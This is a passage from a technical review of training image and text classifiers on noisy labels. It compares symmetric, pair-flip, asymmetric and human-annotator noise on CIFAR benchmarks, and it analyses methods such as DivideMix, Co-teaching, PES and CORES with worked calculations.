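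However, a linear classifier can memorize labels too. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports training one on frozen features of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from the EfficientNet-B0 network. Flipping 40 percent of the labels lowered accuracy from 88.8 to 49.0 percent. Each image had 1,280 features, so a ten-class classifier has 12,800 weights, enough to fit many individual labels.

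Most of the loss was avoidable. Keeping only the 60 directions along which the features varied most brought accuracy back to 85.0 percent. Keeping all the features but penalizing large weights more heavily gave 85.9 percent, although Wang and Zhang used 1,000 clean images to choose the penalty. Zhu and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation on the noisy labels, which probably helps explain why their curves were so flat.

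On CIFAR-100, Wang and Zhang flipped up to 80 percent of the labels. With 5,000 images, that leaves about 10 correct labels per class. At that noise level, the default classifier scored 14.5 percent, and using the best number of directions raised the score to 19.0 percent.

Frozen features also fail to protect a classifier from label noise when the classes are hard to tell apart. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, applied DINOv2 to photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. A linear classifier's average accuracy across the classes fell from 62.2 percent with clean labels to 40.9 percent with 40 percent symmetric noise. The losses on correct and wrong labels overlapped by 61 percent, so loss was a poor way to tell which labels were correct. ELR had the highest accuracy at this noise level, 55.6 percent.

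The skin-image classes also vary widely in size, from 239 images in the smallest to 12,875 in the largest. At 40 percent symmetric noise, images wrongly labeled as the smallest class outnumber those correctly labeled as it by roughly eight or ten to one, depending on whether the noise can reassign an image its true label (my calculation). CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem because its classes are equal in size, so the two experiments differ in more than feature quality.

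### A few clean labels

With semi-supervised learning, CIFAR-10 needs few labels if they are correct. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) trained FixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, with a small number of clean labels and left the other training images unlabeled. The table compares their results with those of C2D with DivideMix and includes calculated bit counts.

| Labels | Total information | Accuracy |
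|---|---|---|
| 40 clean | 133 bits | 88.6% |
| 250 clean | 830 bits | 94.9% |
| 4,000 clean | 13,290 bits | 95.7% |
| 50,000 with 95% replaced | 720 bits | 89.2% |
| 50,000 with 90% replaced | 2,640 bits | 93.6% |

FixMatch reaches 88.6 percent accuracy with four labels per class, and going from 250 labels to 4,000 adds less than a point. The 50,000 labels with 90 percent replaced carry as much information as about 800 clean labels, well above the number at which FixMatch levels off. This compares scale and does not predict accuracy, and the two methods use different networks. But it makes the noisy-label results less surprising, because the labels contain far more information than the task requires.

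Zheltonozhskii and colleagues made a closer comparison on CIFAR-100 by giving MixMatch as many clean labels as the noisy training set had correct ones, about 5,450 at 90 percent noise. MixMatch with SimCLR pretraining reached 66.1 percent accuracy, and C2D with a 50-layer network reached 64.3 percent. Knowing which labels were correct therefore added only about two points.

### Do the labels only name the classes?

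These results suggest that pretraining sorts the images into groups that correspond to the classes, and that the noisy labels only determine each group's name, much as a vote would. If the ten classes of CIFAR-10 formed ten perfectly separate groups, choosing the right names would take only about 22 bits of information (log₂ of 10!).

This works only if each class forms its own group and the correct label is the most common one in every group. The frozen-feature experiments show that, in practice, the classifier must also be too restricted to memorize the labels of individual images.

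CIFAR-10 comes close to meeting these conditions. Wang and Zhang measured how far apart the class averages lie along each direction in three sets of pretrained features. Each set had 512 or 1,280 directions, and the 40 with the most variation contained at least 98.5 percent of the differences between the classes. The differences between CIFAR-10 classes are thus among the largest differences between the images.

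The vote is also very safe at 90 percent noise, where correct labels are about twice as common as labels of any one wrong class. At 95 percent, a pure group of 5,000 cats would have about 725 "cat" labels and 475 of each other class, and the lead of 250 is still about seven times its standard deviation. The vote would begin to fail only near 99 percent, where the group would have about 545 "cat" labels and 495 of each other class, and about one group in four would get the wrong name.

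Actual accuracy starts to fall earlier than that. Between 90 and 95 percent noise, C2D with DivideMix loses about 4 points, and pretrained networks with plain cross-entropy lose 17. Neither paper tests higher noise rates, so they don't show where accuracy falls to chance. In theory that happens only when all the labels are random. The early decline is probably due to memorization, since these networks can still change all their weights to fit the noisy labels. Fooladgar and colleagues report a severe case on a version of CIFAR-100 with many wrong labels and unrelated images, where pretraining without any other protection reached 47.5 percent accuracy at best and ended at 19.9.

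CIFAR-100 is stronger evidence against the interpretation. At 90 percent replacement, correct labels outnumber each wrong kind by about twelve to one, so the vote would almost never fail. The whole set carries about 12,000 bits by the formula for information per label, and naming 100 groups takes about 525. Yet C2D reached 58.7 percent accuracy, or 64.3 percent with the larger network. The labels are sufficient to name the classes, so the shortfall must come from the groups.

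CIFAR-100 has five kinds of tree and five kinds of large carnivore, for example, and pretraining does not separate such classes cleanly. The network has to learn from the labels where one class ends and the next begins, which takes many more labels than naming groups that are already separate. When Zheltonozhskii and colleagues increased the clean CIFAR-100 labels from about 5,450 to 10,400, MixMatch without pretraining gained almost 6 points, although the original 55 or so per class would have been plenty if labels only named existing groups.

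Noise also reduces accuracy more when the classes are less distinct. Ghosh and Lan's pretrained network scored 94.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 75.4 percent on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. When trained with generalized cross-entropy at 90 percent noise, it scored 6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 19 points lower on CIFAR-100. Consistent with this, Fan and Li found that at 80 percent noise, two CIFAR-10 images of the same class had an average similarity of 0.63, barely more than the 0.58 for two images of related classes.

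Robust LR does well on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise without separate pretraining. But it also learns from the images, and it did badly when Chen and colleagues removed the strong image alterations. The network can evidently learn the groups during the main training instead of before it.

So the interpretation is roughly right for CIFAR-10 but wrong for CIFAR-100, where the labels are also needed to determine the boundaries between classes. This means that a strong model trained on bad labels can reach high accuracy only if the wanted distinction already stands out in its features, even if the model can detect that distinction. For example, a network can easily detect which way a cat is facing, but SimCLR trains it to give mirrored copies of a picture nearly the same features. Cats facing left and cats facing right would then not form separate groups that very noisy labels could identify,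 even though the same network needs only a few labels to recognize a cat.

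## Two-way confusion and two-class tasks

When 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels are replaced, the correct label is still the most common one for images of each class, because the errors are spread over nine other classes. In a two-class task, every error goes to the same wrong class, so the correct label is no longer the most common once half the labels are wrong.

### Above 50 percent wrong labels

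Suppose that 90 percent of the labels in a balanced set of cats and dogs are wrong, which is what "90 percent noise" means under the flip convention. Nine in ten cats are then labeled "dog", and a network that learns the labels well will call nearly every cat a dog. By the formula for information per label, each label still carries 0.53 bits, as much as one that is 90 percent likely to be correct, because swapping the two names would make 90 percent of the labels correct. With two classes, "90 percent noise" therefore means near-chance supervision only under the replacement convention, where 45 percent of the labels are wrong.

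The same limit of one half applies to pair-flip noise with any number of classes, as *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) notes, because all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

Ten-class labels with symmetric noise also become misleading, but only when more than 90 percent are wrong. Zhu and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 labels to random wrong classes and trained a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features. Its accuracy was 95.5 percent with 80 percent of the labels wrong, 10.1 percent with 90 percent wrong and 0.03 percent with all of them wrong. In the last case, it named the correct class for only 3 of the 10,000 test images, which would be very unlikely if it could not tell the classes apart.

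Finding out whether the names are reversed takes outside information, but only a little if the student has learned the distinction well. If a student is either 80 percent right or 80 percent wrong, 20 clean labels will nearly always show which. Checking a near-chance supervisor directly takes more labels. If the supervisor is 55 percent accurate, its lead over guessing reaches two standard errors at about 400 clean labels (arithmetic).

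### Pair-flip noise at 45 percent

Pair-flip noise at 45 percent is the image benchmark closest to a near-chance two-class supervisor. The correct label leads the only other possible label by 55 percent to 45, the same 10-point margin as when 90 percent of CIFAR-10 labels are replaced. Priebe and colleagues say this noise effectively reduces the ten-class problem to a two-class one, since each class has only two possible labels.

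The benchmark is still easier than a real two-class task in one respect, because its labels show more clearly which images belong together. Mislabeled images always get the next class in the list, so a cat is labeled "cat" or "deer", and a deer is labeled "deer" or "dog". Since no deer is labeled "cat", the labels make it easy to separate cats from deer, and the only hard part is matching each group to its name. In a two-class task, cats and dogs get the same two labels in nearly the same proportions, so the labels are a poor guide to the groups as well as their names.

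Han and colleagues tested several methods at this noise level. The figures are averages over the last ten epochs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.5% | 0.2% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.0% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

The second network helps much more here than under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching beats MentorNet's single network by 14.5 points, compared with 3 points at 50 percent symmetric noise. A network that mistakes some cats for deer will tend to select the ones labeled "deer". Here 45 percent of all cats have that label, compared with 5.6 percent under 50 percent symmetric noise. About eight times as many labels therefore confirm a single network's mistake, so a second network that makes different mistakes helps more. On CIFAR-100, however, Co-teaching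 gains less than 3 points over ordinary training.

As with symmetric noise, Co-teaching did better on MNIST when it discarded a larger share of images than the noise rate. Accuracy rose from 87.6 to 97.9 percent when Han and colleagues raised the share discarded from 45 to 56 percent.

Loss correction, which adjusts for an estimated transition matrix, scored far below chance (10 percent) on MNIST. The network must have learned to distinguish the digits but assigned the wrong label to nearly all of them.

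Han and colleagues explain only that the method depends heavily on a correct estimate of the matrix. A likely reason for the complete failure is that two different matrices fit the labels equally well. If a group of similar digits is labeled "3" 55 percent of the time and "4" 45 percent, the digits could be threes with 45 percent of their labels wrong or fours with 55 percent wrong. Assuming that most labels are correct rules out the second reading, but when the percentages are this close, a small error in the estimate can make that reading possible again.

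A few clean labels can correct the class names a network assigns if it has learned good features. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) gives an example with flipped CIFAR-100 labels. In its hardest setting, ordinary training reached 7.4 percent accuracy, while features from a DivideMix network, combined with ten clean labels per class, gave 73.8 percent.

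### Why selection gains less with two classes

Small-loss selection mostly keeps labels that match the network's own prediction. A match is weaker evidence that a label is correct when a wrong label could easily match by chance.

Suppose that a network is right with probability a, that its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong classes, and that they are independent of the label errors. Let c be the probability of the correct label and w the probability of each wrong one. The network and the label can agree in two ways:

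- Both are correct, with probability a × c.
- The network picks a wrong class and the label happens to name the same one, with probability (1 − a) × w.

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a label is correct if the network agrees with it:

odds = a/(1 − a) × c/w

The last factor is 19/9, or 2.11, for CIFAR-10 with 90 percent of the labels replaced. For a two-class label that is 55 percent likely to be correct, it is 55/45, or 1.22. The table shows the resulting calculated share of correct labels among those selected.

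| Network accuracy | CIFAR-10, 90% replaced | Two classes, 55% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 55% |
| 60% | 76% | 65% |
| 70% | 83% | 74% |
| 80% | 89% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% |

When the network is 60 percent accurate, the selected labels are 76 percent correct in the ten-class task but only 65 percent correct in the two-class task. The selected labels are the network's own predictions on those images, so selection improves on the network's average accuracy by 16 points with ten classes and 5 points with two. A network with 50 percent accuracy has already learned a great deal in the ten-class task, but in the two-class task it is guessing, and selecting labels with it does not improve them.

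Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) report measurements in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* that can be used to check this formula. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs and selected every image whose label matched the network's average prediction over two altered copies of the image.

| | 50% symmetric (flip) | 45% pair-flip |
|---|---|---|
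| Network accuracy on clean test images | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Correct among all labels | 50% | 55% |
| Correct among selected labels, measured | 94.7% | 72.5% |
| Correct among selected labels, by the formula | 95.6% | 65.3% |

For symmetric noise, the formula is off by only a point. The 65.3 percent predicted for pair-flip noise is based on the assumption that all the network's mistakes go to the paired class, as they would in a two-class task. If the mistakes were spread evenly over nine classes, the formula would give 94.4 percent. The measured value is much closer to 65.3 percent and corresponds to about seven in ten mistakes going to the paired class. Training on pair-flip labels evidently teaches the network to make the same kind of mistake that the labels contain.

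The figures of Bai and colleagues also imply that the network agreed with about 31 percent of the wrong labels under pair-flip noise, but with only 4 percent under symmetric noise. (The formula is approximate in both cases because the network trained on the same labels that it was judging, so its mistakes are not fully independent of theirs.)

### Later methods at 45 percent

Bai and colleagues introduced progressive early stopping (PES), which gives different layers different amounts of training. To test which layers label noise harms most, they trained a network on noisy labels, froze its layers up to a certain point and retrained the rest on clean labels. The later layers reached their best state sooner than the earlier ones and then deteriorated more.

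For their strongest results on CIFAR-10, they trained the whole network for 20 epochs, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer from scratch for 5 epochs. They then kept the labels that matched the network's predictions and used the other images as unlabeled data for MixMatch, updating the selection every epoch.

They also ran older methods under both kinds of noise. In the symmetric columns, 50 percent of the labels are replaced at random, which makes 45 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong. The two CIFAR-10 columns therefore have the same number of errors and differ only in how those errors are arranged.

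| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, pair-flip | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 82.4% | 57.1% | 44.2% |
| DivideMix | 94.6% | 85.6% | 72.7% | 48.2% |
| ELR+ | 93.6% | 86.1% | 71.0% | 65.3% |
| PES with MixMatch | 95.1% | 94.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% |

Concentrating the errors on one class lowers DivideMix's accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 24 on CIFAR-100, but lowers PES's by less than a point on either. It is unclear why PES does better. In the 25-epoch test, retraining the later layers raised the share of selected labels that were correct only from 72.5 to 73.0 percent, which seems too little to explain a 9-point lead over DivideMix. The selection rule may matter more, since PES compares labels with predictions while DivideMix sorts images by loss. The paper doesn't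 separate the effects of retraining and the selection rule at 45 percent pair-flip noise.

Network design may also matter. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (Han, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures on CIFAR-10 at 45 percent pair-flip noise. The convolutional networks did well in the first epochs and then overfitted the noise, while the transformers improved slowly and ended up more accurate.

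Much recent work tests lower rates, at which pair-flip noise is much easier. At 40 percent, the correct label is 20 points more common than the wrong one within each class, twice the margin at 45 percent. *CARE* (2026) reports 70.7 percent accuracy at 40 percent pair-flip noise on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, compared with 67.0 percent without its method. With symmetric noise at the same rate, the method reached 74.1 percent.

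At a 20 percent noise rate, pair-flip noise may do no more harm than symmetric noise. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a nine-layer network scored 90.0 percent on CIFAR-10 with pair-flip noise and 89.2 percent with symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 68.8 and 63.7 percent. With pair-flip noise at this rate, the correct label still leads by 60 percentage points, and the labels carry more information because they narrow the answer to two classes.

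Pair-flip noise can also make small-loss selection fail on text. *AlleNoise* (2024) tested methods for noisy labels on a large text classification task with 40 percent of the labels wrong. Self-paced learning, which selects small-loss examples with a single model, scored 65.3 percent with symmetric noise but only 44.9 percent with pair-flip noise. PRL fell only from 65.0 to 62.2 percent, and Co-teaching consistently did better than ordinary training.

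### Asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10

The other common test of two-way confusion is 40 percent asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, it mislabels 40 percent of the images in five of the ten classes, so only 20 percent of all labels are wrong. The usual MNIST version, which *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) lists, also affects only five of the ten digits.

The amount of confusion also varies between labels. About 40 percent of images labeled "cat" are really dogs, about 29 percent of those labeled "automobile" are trucks, and every image labeled "truck" is a truck (calculated). Cats and dogs come closest to a two-class task, with a margin of 20 points between the cats and the dogs labeled "cat".

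Li and colleagues compared these methods at 40 percent, the highest rate they use, because above 50 percent the labels would favor the wrong names for some classes:

| Method | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 72.3% |
| Loss correction | 87.2% | 83.1% |
| M-correction | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| Meta-Learning | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| DivideMix | 93.4% | 92.1% |

Loss correction works here, unlike at 45 percent pair-flip noise. DivideMix must also have learned the five affected classes fairly well, because its best accuracy on them would be 86.8 percent even if all its mistakes fell in those classes.

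Asymmetric noise also required a change to the warm-up of DivideMix. The networks quickly fitted the wrong labels and became very confident, so most images had a loss close to zero. The mixture model then had almost no difference in loss with which to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Li and colleagues therefore trained with

warm-up loss = cross-entropy − H

where H is the entropy of the network's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. A prediction of 99 percent cat and 1 percent dog has an entropy of 0.06, and a prediction of 60 and 40 percent has an entropy of 0.67. Subtracting H rewards less confident predictions, which keeps the losses spread out enough for the mixture model to divide them.

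Label refinement, which blends each trusted label with the network's prediction, also mattered far more than under symmetric noise. Removing it lowered the best accuracy from 93.4 to 87.7 percent, but by only 0.2 points at 80 percent symmetric noise. Many wrong labels probably end up in the trusted set, because "dog" is a plausible label for a cat. Li and colleagues also set the weight of the loss on the unlabeled set to zero in this experiment, so the guessed labels affected training only through mixup.

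Selection can also leave the classes unbalanced, since the noise affects only some of them. Fooladgar and colleagues found that UNICON and PropMix did better than their own Manifold DivideMix at high rates of asymmetric noise, and they attributed this to the way those methods balance the classes.

### Experiments with two real classes

There seem to be very few published experiments that train deep networks on real two-class tasks with 40 to 49 percent random label errors, whether for ordinary photographs, medical images or text. The tabular tasks in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* include detecting credit card fraud and poisonous mushrooms, but only at 20 percent noise.

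The closest image experiment, in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (2018), trains networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 without labeling individual images. Training uses two sets of images and the share of each class in each set. If one class makes up 70 percent of the first set and 30 percent of the second, this resembles using each image's set as its label, with 30 percent of the labels wrong.

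| Class share in the two sets | Equivalent wrong labels | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10% | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| 80% and 20% | 20% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| 70% and 30% | 30% | 95.8% | 88.1% |

Accuracy falls by less than 2 points on either dataset as the equivalent error rate triples. The method uses the class shares, but misstating them by up to 20 percent changed the CIFAR-10 accuracy in the last row by only about 0.1 points.

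These results can't simply be extended to 45 percent label noise, where the margin would shrink from 40 points to 10. By Zhu and colleagues' bound, the same guarantee would require 16 times as many labels.

Particle physicists use the same approach because they can't label individual collisions by hand. *Classification without labels* (2017) trains a network to tell whether a quark or a gluon produced a jet, which is a spray of particles. It uses two simulated mixtures, one with 80 percent quark jets and the other with 20 percent. The network has two layers of 30 units, and the training sets contain 25,000 and 150,000 events.

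*Quark-versus-gluon tagging in CMS Open Data with CWoLa and TopicFlow* (2023) explains why this can work as well as training on pure samples. Let L be how many times more likely a jet's measurements are for a quark than for a gluon, and let f₁ and f₂ be the quark shares of the two mixtures. The same ratio for the mixtures is

(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)

If f₁ is larger than f₂, this ratio rises whenever L rises. The best classifier for the mixtures therefore ranks jets in the same order as the best classifier for quarks and gluons. This assumes that quark jets look the same in both mixtures, and that gluon jets do too. The corresponding assumption for random label noise is that errors don't depend on the input.

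Learning is difficult near 50 percent because the ratio hardly varies. The mixing proportions limit the ratio to between 0.25 and 4 for 80 and 20 percent mixtures, but to between 0.82 and 1.22 for 55 and 45 percent mixtures, however clear the jet is. The network then has to learn much fainter differences, and limited training data can keep it below the accuracy of full supervision, according to the 2023 paper.

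A two-class supervisor may also mislabel one class more often than the other. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this on simulated points in the plane, using a network with two hidden layers of 15 units. At low noise, even very unequal error rates did little harm. At moderate noise, even a modest difference lowered accuracy significantly unless the researchers adjusted the network's threshold for choosing between the classes.

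The problem becomes severe when the supervisor's accuracy is close to chance. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 48 percent of cats and 42 percent of dogs, so that it is 55 percent accurate on a balanced set. If a picture has probability p of being a cat, the probability that its label is "cat" is 0.42 + 0.10p. This exceeds one half only when p is above 0.8, so a network that learns the label probabilities perfectly will still answer "dog" for many pictures that are probably cats. If the error rates are instead 50 and 40 percent, the supervisor's accuracy is the same, but the probability of the label "cat" never exceeds one half, so the network has no basis for answering "cat" for any picture.

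In both cases, the network still ranks the pictures correctly, so moving the threshold fixes the problem. With error rates of 48 and 42 percent, the right threshold is 47 percent instead of 50. Someone who knows that cats and dogs are equally common can find a good threshold without clean labels by choosing the one that puts half the pictures in each class.

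## Human and instance-dependent label errors

In nearly all the experiments so far, the chance of a label error depended at most on the image's true class. People and models also make errors that depend on what a particular image shows. When supervisors make such errors, their accuracy alone doesn't determine what a student can learn from their labels.

### Two labelers with the same accuracy

Suppose two labelers sort a balanced set of photographs into cats and dogs, and both are 55 percent accurate. One, the coin-toss labeler, recognizes every animal but gives the wrong answer with 45 percent probability, independently for each picture. The other, the background labeler, ignores the animal and calls everything photographed indoors a cat and everything outdoors a dog. If 55 percent of the cats are indoors and 55 percent of the dogs are outdoors, this labeler mislabels the outdoor cats and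 the indoor dogs, which make up 45 percent of the pictures.

More data compensates for the coin-toss labeler's errors. Among 10,000 similar cats, about 5,500 would be labeled "cat" and 4,500 "dog", and this lead of 1,000 is about ten times its standard deviation. But if those cats were outdoors, the background labeler would label all of them "dog". As a network sees more of these labels, it learns the background rule better and its accuracy approaches 55 percent.

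| | Coin-toss labeler | Background labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Chance of a correct label | 55% on every picture | 100% on 55% of pictures, 0% on the rest |
| Highest possible agreement with new labels from the same labeler | 55% | 100% |
| True accuracy of a student that learns the labels perfectly | 100% | 55% |

The third row gives a way to tell the two apart. If a supervisor is known to be 55 percent accurate and a student correctly predicts the supervisor's labels on 80 percent of new pictures, the supervisor's errors can't all be random. This test requires no clean labels beyond those used to measure the supervisor's accuracy, but it doesn't show which labels are wrong.

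Small-loss selection relies on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones, so it fails on the background labeler, which produces both with a single rule. A network that has learned the rule has a loss near zero on all the labels. If Co-teaching then has to drop 45 percent of the pictures, it will drop those with an unclear background, and the remaining labels will still be about 55 percent correct. A second network doesn't help, because it learns the same rule.

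The outcome also depends on how hard the rule is to learn. Suppose instead that a labeler recognizes the animals but swaps the two names on every indoor picture, and that 45 percent of the cats and 45 percent of the dogs are indoors. This labeler is also 55 percent accurate, but the background alone no longer predicts the label. A logistic regression with species and background as separate inputs can't represent the swap, so with enough data it would predict the label from the species and classify every picture correctly. A deep network can represent the swap, but it may learn the species first, in which case stopping training early would help.

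### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues developed a measure that separates the two labelers. They calculate relative signal strength for each image, by comparing the most likely class with every other class j:

signal strength = the smallest value, over all j, of (lead over j under the noisy labels) / (lead over j under the clean labels)

Suppose a picture certainly shows a dog, and labelers call it a dog 60 percent of the time, a cat 30 percent and a horse 10 percent. The smallest lead "dog" has is over "cat". That lead is 30 points under the noisy labels and 100 under clean ones, so the signal strength is 30/100, or 0.3. If the most common noisy label is wrong, the signal strength is 0.

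For two classes, let p be the probability of "cat" under clean labels and q its probability under noisy labels. The signal strength is (q − ½)/(p − ½), or 0 if that ratio is negative. It is 0.1 on every picture for the coin-toss labeler, while for the background labeler it is 1 on 55 percent of the pictures and 0 on the rest.

The bound on ordinary training given earlier, (1/κ) × √(V/n), applies when every image has a signal strength above κ. In general, a classifier trained as if the noise did not exist exceeds the lowest possible error by at most about

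s + (1/κ) × √(V/n)

where s is the share of images with a signal strength of κ or less. Collecting more labels shrinks the second term but leaves s unchanged. The coin-toss labeler has an s of 0 for any κ below 0.1, so the error can fall to the minimum. The background labeler has an s of 45 percent however small κ is.

This refines the result in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, where the worst-case error cannot fall below an amount proportional to the noise level. Both labelers have a noise level of 45 percent, but only the background labeler's errors still affect the classifier when training data is unlimited.

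Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error much below this bound without further assumptions. The background labeler's labels are exactly what an accurate labeler would produce if all cats lived indoors and all dogs outdoors. A method that overrides the labels would be right about the real animals but wrong in that hypothetical case, and the two cases can't be told apart from the labels alone. Ignoring the noise can therefore be nearly optimal, because a more sophisticated method has no extra information to use.

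However, "nearly optimal" is a weaker claim for two classes than for ten. For K classes, the lower limit on the error is (K − 1)/K × s, plus a term that shrinks with more data. With ten classes and an s of 45 percent, that limit is 40.5 percent, close to the 45 percent for a learner that ignores the noise. With two classes it is 22.5 percent, half as much. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner could reach the lower limit by guessing at random on the images with low signal strength, but it would have to identify those images.

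The proof also covers the worst case over all possible tasks, so it does not account for helpful structure in the images. If cats and dogs form two obvious groups regardless of background, a method that assumes the classes match those groups could do better.

### Human labels for CIFAR

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied human errors by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labeled each CIFAR-10 picture, earning three cents for every ten pictures plus bonuses for completing many tasks. The researchers rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but did not use the original labels to check anyone's work. One worker labeled each CIFAR-100 picture, choosing first among 20 groups of classes and then among the classes in that group, with an example picture shown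 for each class.

The resulting datasets are called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. CIFAR-10N comes with several sets of labels:

| Labels | Choice of label for each image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | Majority of three answers, or a random one if all differ | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | A wrong answer if any of the three is wrong | 40.2% |
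| CIFAR-100N | One worker's answer | 40.2% |

The usual test of heavy human label noise is CIFAR-10's Worst label set, in which 40 percent of the labels are wrong. Wei and colleagues collected three labels per image and chose a wrong one whenever there was one. The workers were individually about 82 percent accurate, and none of the three original sets of labels was nearly as noisy as the Worst set. This selection makes hard images look much harder. If each of the three workers independently has a 21 percent chance of mislabeling an image, its Worst label has about a 51 percent chance of being wrong (1 − 0.79³).

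The workers' errors clustered on certain pictures, but only mildly. At least one of the three workers was wrong on 40.2 percent of the pictures. That figure would be about 44 percent if their errors were unrelated, and about 18 percent if they all erred on the same pictures. All three agreed on 60.27 percent of the pictures and were all correct on 59.79 percent, so they agreed on the same wrong label for only 0.48 percent. By this measure, the workers resemble the coin-toss labeler much more than the background labeler.

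Human annotators' errors have clear patterns. In CIFAR-10N, workers often confused trucks with automobiles, and they chose "automobile" more readily than "truck". In CIFAR-100N, they labeled about 20 percent of snakes as worms and about 20 percent of worms as snakes. For three of the classes that Wei and colleagues examined (pine trees, shrews and streetcars), one wrong label was more common than the correct one, so a network that learns the label probabilities well will usually misclassify those pictures. Each class has 500 training pictures, but workers used the label "streetcar" only about 200 times and "man" at least 750 times.

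Some of the disagreement isn't ordinary error, because an image can fit more than one label. CIFAR-100 includes pictures of men holding flatfish, which are officially labeled "flatfish" but which the workers tended to label "man".

Wei and colleagues also tested whether errors vary within a class. They split each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar images and found that workers made different mistakes on different groups. Synthetic labels generated with the same overall confusion between classes did not show this variation. The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶, but it treats ten repeated measurements on the same labels as separate evidence, so the result is less certain than such a small p-value would normally mean. The test also doesn't measure how much the variation affects training.

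### Training on human labels

To measure that, Wei and colleagues trained 34-layer ResNets on the human labels and on synthetic labels that confuse the same classes at the same rates. In the synthetic labels, any two pictures of trucks are equally likely to become automobiles. The accuracies for synthetic labels in this table are arithmetic from the differences they report:

| Method | CIFAR-10N Worst | Synthetic version | CIFAR-100N | Synthetic version |
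|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7% | 86.7% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Loss correction | 79.8% | 86.9% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 85.9% | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 92.9% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, human errors lowered accuracy by 9 points more than synthetic errors between the same classes. The network also memorized the wrong human labels more easily than the wrong synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to workers making more mistakes on misleading or ambiguous pictures, where a wrong label partly fits what the picture shows.

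For DivideMix the difference is only 0.3 points, and its accuracy of 92.6 percent is less than 3 points below what it reaches with clean labels. PES, which retrains the final layers and then uses MixMatch, reached 92.7 percent. On CIFAR-100N, human and synthetic errors lowered accuracy by about the same amount for each method.

These results support a fairly optimistic view of human labels. If people mostly err on ambiguous pictures, the clear pictures in each class keep their correct labels, and a network can learn the class from those. Methods designed for random noise then work well even when 40 percent of the labels are wrong. But if a two-class supervisor is wrong 45 percent of the time, either nearly half the pictures are ambiguous to it or it also makes many mistakes on clear ones.

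### Synthetic instance-dependent noise

Researchers who want more errors than people make have to generate them. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, used a common recipe that follows a 2020 method by Xia and colleagues:

1. Draw an error rate for each image from a bell curve around the intended average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.
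2. Draw a large table of random numbers, with one column for each class.
3. Multiply the image's features by this table to get a score for each class, and remove the true class.
4. Turn the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to the image's error rate.
5. Draw the label from these probabilities, with the true class getting the rest.

Identical images with the same true class therefore get the same ranking of wrong labels. But the error rate in step 1 doesn't depend on the picture, so a clear picture of a cat is as likely to get a high rate as a blurry one. The recipe makes the kind of mistake depend on the picture, as it does in human errors, but leaves out the human tendency to err on ambiguous pictures.

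Each image's label errors also fall mostly on one wrong class. If the features are the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image, scaled from 0 to 1, the class scores usually differ so much that one wrong class gets over 90 percent of the error probability (calculated here). The label is then mostly one of two classes, as with pair-flip noise, except that the wrong class varies from image to image. At an average noise rate of 60 percent, the most likely wrong label is more probable than the correct one for most images.

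Even so, a network can do well with 60 percent label noise, probably because it groups pictures by content rather than by raw pixels. Cat pictures that tend to get different wrong labels then end up in the same group, where the correct label may still be the most common. This can't happen with two classes, because every mislabeled cat picture gets the same wrong label.

### CORES

Cheng and colleagues designed CORES to filter out instance-dependent errors without knowing the noise rate. It trains with

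loss = cross-entropy on the given label − β × average cross-entropy over all labels

where the average weights each label by how common it is in the noisy dataset. Subtracting the average rewards confident predictions. With two equally common labels, the average is 2.31 for a prediction of 99 and 1 percent, but only 0.71 for 60 and 40 percent. Cheng and colleagues argue that fitting label noise tends to make a network less confident, so rewarding confidence works against fitting the noise.

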